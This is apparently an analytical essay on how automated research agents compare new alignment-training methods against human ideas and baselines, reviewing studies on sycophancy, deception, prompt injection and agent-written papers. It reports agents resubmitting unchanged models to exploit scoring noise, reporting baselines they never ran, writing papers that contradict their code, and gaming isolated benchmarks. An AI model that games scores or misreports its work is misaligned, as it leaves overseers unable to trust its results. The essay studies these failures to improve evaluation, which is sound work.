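Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains remained when the researchers applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the misbehaviour in conversation with the model under test. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, whether the conversation had one, three or five turns. This is the strongest evidence in the main experiments, because nobody used the audit to choose a method and its scenarios differ from those in the benchmarks.

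The hidden benchmarks are somewhat weaker evidence, because a method can do well on one and still fail on others. In a side experiment, a team of agents optimized a method on a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap. The method also closed 69% of the gap on the benchmark that served as the hidden test for prompt injection in the main study. But it widened the gap by 12% on one related benchmark and closed only 2% on another, so it had not solved the general problem.

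For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Audit score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audits, the middling methods did about as well as the winners. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit levels off. If it does, a large lead on the leaderboard, including one over a human idea, may mean little outside the benchmarks. The paper reports no audits of the human ideas, so it is unknown whether the agents' advantage over people would hold up there.

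### Ideas that nobody could revise

The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training objective, data sources and a way of generating the data. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea as written, ran the training with three random seeds and scored the results.

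The researchers never saw any results, so they could not repair an idea that failed the capability check and received a score of zero. This happened to the only idea for power seeking, which would otherwise have scored 23%. The agents usually tried 150 or more methods per alignment failure and could learn from each other's failed attempts.

For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question, using the model's own answers as targets. The human author described the learning rate and similar settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned them. The agents' version used about half the proposed learning rate and roughly twice as many examples. It also added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The difference in scores may therefore come from tuning as well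 as from the new pairs.

The agents' early ideas were not obviously better than the human ones. The agents overtook the best human idea at once only on reward hacking, and took between 2.8 and 14.5 hours on the other six failures. On social bias, they needed 6.7 hours to find any method that passed the capability check and scored above zero. Five agents submitting their first ideas are roughly comparable to a handful of people submitting one idea each, and on that comparison the agents would have clearly won on only one of the seven failures.

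### The best of 150 methods

The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 scores, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. As a rough estimate of the bias, suppose there are three benchmarks of 200 questions each, the untrained model scores 0.5 on all of them, and 150 equally good methods would each raise that score to 0.8. Random error in the overall score would have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, and the highest of the 150 scores would exceed the true value by almost 9 points on average.

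Real methods differ in quality, so the actual bias is probably smaller. It could account for part of the 14-point lead on deception but very little of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks. In 26 of 1,601 cases, agents tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

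### Starting the agents from human ideas

Chen and colleagues then gave the human ideas to agents. They started 30 new searches from one human idea each and compared them with 30 searches that started without one. Both groups reached similar scores, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

That reading is reasonable, but the same result would appear if the human ideas had been good starting points that mainly lacked tuning. The agents had to implement the human idea faithfully first, but could then change or abandon it. On jailbreaks, teams that started from five different human ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. So the experiment shows that agents can do without these ideas, but it doesn't measure how well the ideas would have done if someone had improved them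 without replacing them.

### The missing baseline

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the agents with a standard published method for each failure, tuned with the same budget. The omission matters because the agents mostly used known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published approach. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a common way of training a model to favour one answer over another.

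The closest substitute is a set of searches on sycophancy in which Chen and colleagues limited the kinds of training the agents could use. The agents still tried at least 150 methods in each search.

| Permitted training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating answers from public datasets | 6.0% |
| Imitating any answers the agents could construct | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the predictions of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
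| Any method | 26.4% |

Tuning alone evidently does not bring simple imitation up to the score of the unrestricted search. The third search, which is the closest to a tuned version of the published approach, reached about 70% of that score. The winning method in the unrestricted search also changed the model's internal activations to get cleaner answers to learn from. That step may be a real improvement, but each figure comes from a single search, and Chen and colleagues report large differences between repeated searches on this failure.

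Prompting is another obvious baseline, which beat sparse autoencoders at steering. The human proposal on deception cites an experiment in which an instruction to be honest raised honesty by 9 to 12 points on MASK, the source of the agents' deception benchmarks. Chen and colleagues do not report how much of the gap such an instruction closes on their models.

An earlier automated agent was also available for comparison, but the August paper does not include it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released this agent, which reduces sycophancy, jailbreaks and other failures, and compared it with methods that do not adapt during the search.

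### The released Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used a baseline that experts had already developed at length. They took an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training, and had Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, create training data for it. The agent tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap in a Petri audit of ten failures, while the released Claude Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

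The agent therefore lost to the strongest baseline in the study, although it came close with only about 2,400 examples and was not allowed to change the training method. The comparison probably favors the agent, because it optimized its data for this audit and the researchers selected its best result on the same audit. Anthropic's production training, by contrast, has to serve many purposes that the audit does not measure.

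Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. That figure compares the amount of training data, which would measure efficiency only if both procedures had been meant to achieve the same thing.

### What the paper and the announcement emphasize

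Chen and colleagues write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison", because the researchers could not revise their ideas. They see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. This caution is in the body of the paper, but the abstract of the first version said only that the human methods did worse than the agents' best. A later version calls the human methods "one-shot". It also drops "reliably" from the title and says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

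The announcement gives the contest more prominence. Anthropic writes that Claude "outscored 28 human safety researchers" and illustrates this with deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. Comparing the best methods on both sides gives 82% for the agents and 68% for the researchers. Anthropic also mentions this smaller lead, describing it as 20% better performance, and repeats the warning that people could not iterate.

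The agents' cost advantage is easier to defend. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one human idea that took the full eight hours. A developer who wants to fix a measurable failure may reasonably prefer the agents even if their ideas are no better than a person's.

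### A fairer experiment

To find out where the agents' lead comes from, researchers could run four searches on each failure, with the same model, the same benchmarks and 150 training runs each:

- agents tune one standard published method, chosen in advance
- agents tune the best human idea without replacing its central mechanism
- the person who proposed that idea revises it after seeing each result
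- agents try anything, as in the original study.

Every search could repair a method that failed the capability check. The researchers would then retrain the four winners with new seeds and score them once on several unused benchmarks and in a Petri audit. They would also audit the untrained model with a good prompt.

If the tuned published method came close to the unrestricted search, most of the agents' lead would come from tuning. If the tuned human idea came close, the original human baseline was mistuned. Only the third search would compare people with agents as researchers, and it would be the most expensive, because 40 hours of a person's time would cost $6,000. The first two would cost at most about $960 each per failure in agent fees at the study's rates, plus around 75 hours of training on one graphics processor.

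## When research agents choose and tune the baselines themselves

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the benchmarks and the agents received scores that they did not compute themselves. An agent that carries out a whole research project also picks the methods to compare against, sets their search ranges, runs both sides and writes the paper. There is a simple argument that such comparisons will favour new methods:

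- the agent earns more reward for a larger margin over the baseline
- effort withheld from the baseline raises that margin
- the agent's report rarely shows how much effort the baseline received
- a reviewer cannot find this out cheaply.

Human researchers have faced similar incentives for decades. Agents could make the problem worse because they produce many more comparisons and because training shapes their behaviour directly. But the evidence is stronger for some of the four premises than for others, and agents' behaviour so far only partly fits the argument.

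### What an agent gains by neglecting the baseline

An agent that tunes the baseline less than the new method can produce a gap even when the two are equally good. In the earlier example of two equally good methods, trying 5 configurations of one and 50 of the other produced a gap of 2.2 points. An agent with 55 runs should expect almost no gap if it divides them almost evenly, and about 4.6 points if it gives the baseline a single run. Moving a run from the baseline to the new method widens the expected gap by lowering the baseline's score and raising the new method's.

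Selecting for large margins can favor weak baselines even if no agent intends to weaken them. Suppose a developer runs many agents on ideas that are all worthless. Half of the agents tune the baseline well, and half leave its score 2 points too low. The measured margin has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and only a margin above 2 points leads to a paper. Agents that tuned the baseline well exceed that threshold 2.3% of the time, and the others exceed it 50% of the time, so about 96% of the papers come from agents that neglected the baseline. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect, because it strengthens careless habits that happen to precede a high reward.

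Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about research errors in general. Training agents on human approval makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer, because those errors lower the reward, but it leaves the errors that reviewers miss. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated where review is weakest, even if no agent is scheming. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is for.

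This is an argument about what training is likely to do, which Bowkis and his co-authors did not measure. They do not single out baselines, but an undertuned baseline fits their description well because it looks like any other row in a table of results.

### Whether agents earn their reward from the margin

A research agent can raise its own score by neglecting the baseline if it runs the baseline itself and its reward depends on how good the finished paper looks. It cannot do so if people fix the reference score in advance, as in the Anthropic studies.

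Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two open-source systems that write whole papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They had the systems work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a sequence of coloured shapes, a newly invented task that could not have been in any model's training data. Both systems choose which experiments to report using an internal reward. This reward was based partly on test results and favoured experiments with high test scores, even when their training or validation results were weak. The flaw was in the systems' design, so it would have inflated results even if the underlying model reported them accurately.

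In the same study, the systems also had to pick four of 20 datasets, each listed with the best earlier score. They tended to pick datasets with high earlier scores, or the first few on the list, and they avoided those on which their own methods did well. An agent seeking an easy win would have had reason to do the opposite. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that the systems deliberately reported only favourable metrics, although the choice of metric could depend on the order in which the task listed them. The systems seem more careless than strategic, but they could still leave a baseline untuned through carelessness.

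### What a reviewer can find out

Human authors seldom report how they tuned their baselines, and research on agents has similar gaps. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave twelve papers on agent benchmarks an average disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmark. Part of the difference comes from an extra item that applies only to agents. The audit found no false statements. Every score of zero came from an omission, and even stricter reviewers cannot check details that a paper leaves out.

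The records behind agent-written reports are often incomplete too. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by automated research agents and found that 92 lacked the evidence needed for reliable checking. A dataset or trained model was unavailable in 79 of these, the code was missing in ten, and the report was missing in three.

Complete records make these faults easier to detect. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether a research run contained one of the four faults they studied. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is close to guessing, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. Human reviewers also do poorly with only the manuscript. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite controlled trials in which reviewers found a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted.

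Reviewers can't tell from a manuscript how much tuning each method received. With the agent's full logs, they can count the configurations it tried for the baselines and for the proposed method, but they still can't tell whether untried settings would have done better. On MovieLens 10M, experts had to rerun the baselines to find that out.

### Missing and invented baselines in 117 papers

The largest study of how agents treat baselines is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It presents ResearchArena, which lets ordinary coding agents carry out research with little guidance. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. The agents had instructions to include at least two baselines, one simple and one strong or recent, and to give all of them "equivalent effort (same compute, same tuning)". They also had instructions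 never to choose intentionally weak baselines and to use the test set only once.

Two of the researchers then checked every paper against its code and results.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper contradicts the code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Experiments depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Too few experiments for the claim | 26% | 41% | 82% |
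| Review score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Review score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |

Kimi Code reported results for baselines it had never run. Some plans named a baseline that was missing from the code. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines, even when their own related-work sections mentioned newer ones. A Claude Code paper on data-cleaning pipelines neither cited nor tested ShapleyPipe, an earlier method that closely resembled its own.

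The drop in review scores is only a rough measure of what the code revealed, because different reviewers gave the two sets of scores. One outside program scored the manuscripts, and the three agents scored the papers with code. The agents varied widely in severity, with average scores from 2.9 for Codex to 5.7 for Kimi Code.

Zhang and her co-authors concentrated on faults that anyone can verify, such as a number that differs from the results file. They did not count undertuned baselines, the fault that the incentive argument predicts most directly. A baseline that an agent ran badly but reported accurately would have passed their check. The study shows that telling agents to treat baselines fairly is not enough, but it does not show how often agents undertune them.

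The agents also behaved very differently under the same instructions. Codex rarely reported anything its files did not support, and several of its papers presented negative results or gave competing methods matched budgets. All three agents had the same incentive, so their behavior must also depend on the model.

### An agent that overturned its own result

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton University, found better conduct in a much smaller sample. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs for each question. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

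The researchers read the agents' code and logs and found no significant reward hacking, meaning attempts to get a good review by hiding or misrepresenting results. This surprised them. Seven of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected selective reporting. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One agent, working on ways to steer a model's personality, gave a rival method the same training budget as its own. The comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent reported this, which is the opposite of what the incentive argument predicts.

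The other agent, which had to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data, was less careful with its comparisons. In its final review, it noted that its evidence came from comparisons with reimplementations of competing methods, which is weaker than beating their released code.

In both projects, the agents mostly neglected their own ideas. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and the second agent concluded from a few failures that no detector of the intended kind could work. Both used less than half of their budget for model use. A weak test can make a new method look ineffective when it works, just as a weak baseline can make it look like an improvement when it isn't. The agents seem to have misjudged how much evidence a claim needs, whether it is for or against a new method.

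Two projects cannot show how common such honesty is, and the agents knew that reviewers would evaluate their papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a failure measured on one model is weak evidence about later ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tested nine older and newer agents on open research problems from 15 papers. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of the 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. Yet none of the 135 submissions was fully valid, and 120 failed a requirement about method or protocol. Honest reporting seems to be improving sooner than experimental thoroughness, and an undertuned baseline is mainly a failure of thoroughness.

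### FML-bench and fixed baselines

Benchmarks for research agents usually avoid the problem by taking the baseline out of the agent's hands. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, chose 18 machine learning tasks, each with a recognized method and its public code. The agent may edit certain files and has 100 chances to run the validation test. The benchmark then takes the version with the best validation score and runs it once on test data that the agent has never seen. The score is

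improvement = (agent's test score − baseline's test score) / (best possible score − worst possible score),

or zero if the agent made things worse. An agent that raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 scores 0.10.

Every agent starts from the same baseline, so the benchmark compares agents fairly. However, the score does not distinguish a new idea from better settings for the old method. If the public code is poorly tuned, an agent may achieve a large improvement just by tuning it.

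ScientistTwo, a research system from Google, improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. It spent about $3,800 per problem on the 33 tasks with a cost analysis. If the system first spent that much on tuning the published method, the number of gains could be much lower than 86, because published scores in other fields have fallen far short of what the same methods achieve when tuned.

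### Elaborate agents against simple search

Developers of research agents have also sometimes compared their own systems with weak baselines. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two simple baselines with systems that improve a program by having language models modify and recombine earlier versions. The simpler baseline generates many separate programs with a model and keeps the best. The other prompts the model with a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully and has it write more.

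They compared both baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. The simpler baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the other did so on six. The test was small, because they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, but ShinkaEvolve showed no clear advantage from its added complexity.

They also found that expert hints in a prompt can give a system an advantage that doesn't show up in its budget. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing circles into a square includes such hints, for example where to place the larger circles. It reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. If only one of two systems gets such hints, the comparison measures human knowledge as well as the quality of the search.

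Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with six agents that all used the same language model. Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, averaged an improvement of 0.192. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas in four stages, averaged 0.193. The other four agents did clearly worse, including one with a more principled tree search.

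More complex searches have won other comparisons at equal budgets. In *RoboPhD* (2026), a system that runs tournaments between candidate agents beat both Autoresearch and a third system on three of four benchmarks, with 1,500 evaluations each, but lost on the simplest task. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrote its own code for eight days. The final version beat the greedy version it started from on four outside benchmarks, and matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. It also used far shorter prompts, so its new search strategy may not be the main reason for the improvement.

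In both cases the winning system's developers ran the comparison, but the results are compatible with Zou and colleagues' finding that greedy search works well when small changes often help, and broader search works well when improvements are rare. Simple search doesn't always win, but it belongs in these comparisons as a baseline because it is strong on some tasks and costs little to run.

### Why alignment methods are harder to check

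In commercial machine learning, people often discover that a baseline was weak after they adopt the new method. A company that switches to an optimizer no faster than AdamW will notice that training costs as much as before. A weak baseline for an alignment method may go unnoticed even after deployment. If serious deception is rare or hard to recognize, a deployed model may look the same whether or not the new method reduces deception more than the old one did.

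Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers cannot safely count a model's misaligned actions in settings where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. In most sciences, later work corrects an early mistake, but an over-optimistic alignment assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

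Researchers also have few recorded scores to compare with, and neither of the Anthropic studies had an established record for its scores. There is no agreed upper limit either. The two studies measured progress towards different limits, so their percentages are not comparable.

The main risk of a weak baseline is that a developer chooses the wrong method, or gives up a well-understood one for a newer one that is no better. A weak baseline doesn't by itself make a model look safer, because a safety assessment should depend on how the model behaves, not on how much better it behaves than another one. A second risk is that people combining evidence count the same error many times. Bowkis and his co-authors point out that research by agents with the same training tends to share errors. If ten papers each compare a different method with the same undertuned baseline, their results may look like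 broad progress even though one mistake explains them all. If agents also design the measures of alignment, a flawed measure affects all the work that relies on it.

### The case for letting agents tune baselines

Agents also remove some of the reasons people neglect baselines. Tuning an old method is tedious and earns researchers little credit. An agent has no career to advance and costs much less than a researcher's time, and a developer can ask it to spend a night on matrix factorization as easily as on a new idea. A program can also log every run, including the failed attempts that people forget or discard. Agents could therefore make comparisons fairer.

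The equal-budget test in the Princeton-led study shows that an agent can do this without a specific request. But an agent may not do the work even when it costs little, and the agents in that study left most of their money unspent. In ResearchArena, giving Codex eight faster graphics processors instead of one slower one did not improve its papers, which suggests that its choice of experiments was limiting their quality.

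Agents also face pressure to be new. ResearchArena instructed agents to find a novel idea and reviewers to treat novelty as the most important criterion. Kimi Code presented a method of its own in 79% of its papers. People wrote these academic incentives into the prompt, and they could instead ask for the best method for a task, old or new. A well-tuned baseline would then be a success for the agent rather than an obstacle.

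### Separate choice of the baseline and equal budgets

One safeguard is to have someone other than the agent that proposes the new method choose the baseline. This would catch the older and missing competitors in ResearchArena, and it would have caught the omission of RM3 in document ranking, but it would not catch a good baseline run with poor settings. Using a second agent to choose costs less than using a person, but if it runs on the same model, it may overlook the same alternative. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

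Agents can also exploit the measurement when the baseline is fixed. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors and measured the results against a fixed reference version. They then put the faster code into real training programs to see whether the gain survived. By this test, the starting agent had exploited the isolated measurement in 55% of cases and the final agent in 32%, so many of the measured speed-ups were of little use.

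Equal, logged tuning budgets address the gap between 5 and 50 configurations. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), for example, the agent and three simpler searches each got 250 evaluations per run, for ten runs, on the same trained networks and with the same set of permitted designs. Such a budget still depends on what counts as an evaluation. For the agent, only attempts that ran successfully counted, so failed code did not use up its budget. The agent received the list of permitted designs only as text and could have ignored it, so the researchers checked the logs for violations and found none.

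The software that runs the experiments should write such logs itself, as *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* recommends, because an agent may leave out failed runs. Even complete logs omit knowledge gained outside the budget. AlgoPerf did not count tuning done before entry, and ShinkaEvolve's hints do not appear in a count of evaluations. Equal budgets do not help if the baseline has a bug or its search range excludes the good settings.

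### A second agent that works for the baseline

A stronger safeguard would be to reward a second agent for raising the baseline's score. This agent would have the same compute and validation data as the proposing agent, and neither would see the test data. The arrangement reverses the incentive to leave the baseline weak, since the second agent gains from finding a better learning rate, a bug or a forgotten trick. In the example with two equal methods, 45 more runs for the baseline would remove the whole margin.

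This arrangement can correct faults that an auditor would miss. *Beyond the Text* and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) both study agents that check research claims against the underlying record. *DiscoveryAgent* plants corrupted claims among an agent's real ones and records which claims the auditors flag. Such an auditor can catch an invented baseline or a wrong number. But if a report accurately states that the agent ran BM25 at its default settings, the auditor has no false claim to flag, and only someone who tries other settings will learn that the score is too low.

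The second agent can cheat to make the baseline look better than it is, for instance by training on leaked test data, so it needs the same monitoring as the first. It may also change the old method so much that it is no longer the same baseline, so someone would have to decide which changes count as tuning. If both agents use the same model, neither may know a trick that an experienced user would try. Every comparison also needs a second search, although many later papers can reuse one strong baseline. Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement for alignment methods.

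### Looking up the best recorded score

It takes much less work to check whether another paper has already reported a better score for the same baseline. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) automated this check for methods that learn from networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. A language model read the tables in 885 peer-reviewed papers and extracted 27,723 results on 111 datasets. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already reported for the same method.

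That percentage needs careful interpretation because it counts a paper if even one result falls short. The papers had an average of about 31 results each. If each result had an independent 3.5% chance of a false alarm, about two thirds of papers would contain at least one. Ritzert did not correct for the number of comparisons, and counted any difference as significant when neither paper reported a standard deviation. The best recorded score for a popular method is also the highest of many, so it is partly luck. Some of the scores may come from incompatible test procedures, despite rules meant to exclude such scores.

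The other figures are harder to explain away. On one dataset, Actor, 29.6% of individual results were below the best recorded score. Ritzert also measured how serious the shortfalls were:

severity = (best recorded score for the method − score in the paper) / (best score of any method − score in the paper).

Severity is the share of the baseline's apparent distance from the best method that would close if the paper used the baseline's best recorded score. If a paper reports 80 for a baseline, another paper reports 84 for the same baseline, and the best method scores 86, the severity is 4/6, or 0.67. Severity was at least 0.5 in 38.5% of cases.

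Simple baselines did well here too. On Cornell, a small dataset of linked web pages, 57.3% of papers reported no method that beat the best known score for a plain neural network that ignores the links.

Papers fell short less often on the Open Graph Benchmark, which has long had a hand-maintained public leaderboard. This suggests that being able to look up results helps, though the benchmark may also have clearer rules or attract more careful authors. Ritzert's system could offer the same service more widely at low cost, since it runs an open model on two graphics processors and can reprocess the whole collection in about three days. A research agent could consult it before every comparison.

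Looking up a baseline's published score is most useful for detecting problems with the agent's own run. If the agent's baseline scores well below the published score, the agent should find out why and run it again. Copying the higher score into the table would repeat the problem from metric learning, where papers reused numbers from different experimental conditions. A lookup can't detect a baseline that everyone has tuned badly, as happened with Bayesian matrix factorization on MovieLens 10M.

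Most alignment problems do not yet have a published record of how well the standard methods perform when tuned. Until they do, the best available protection against a weak baseline is probably to have a person choose it and a second agent tune it. Developers could use the results to build the record by publishing each standard method's tuned score on a fixed open model, with the settings and logs.
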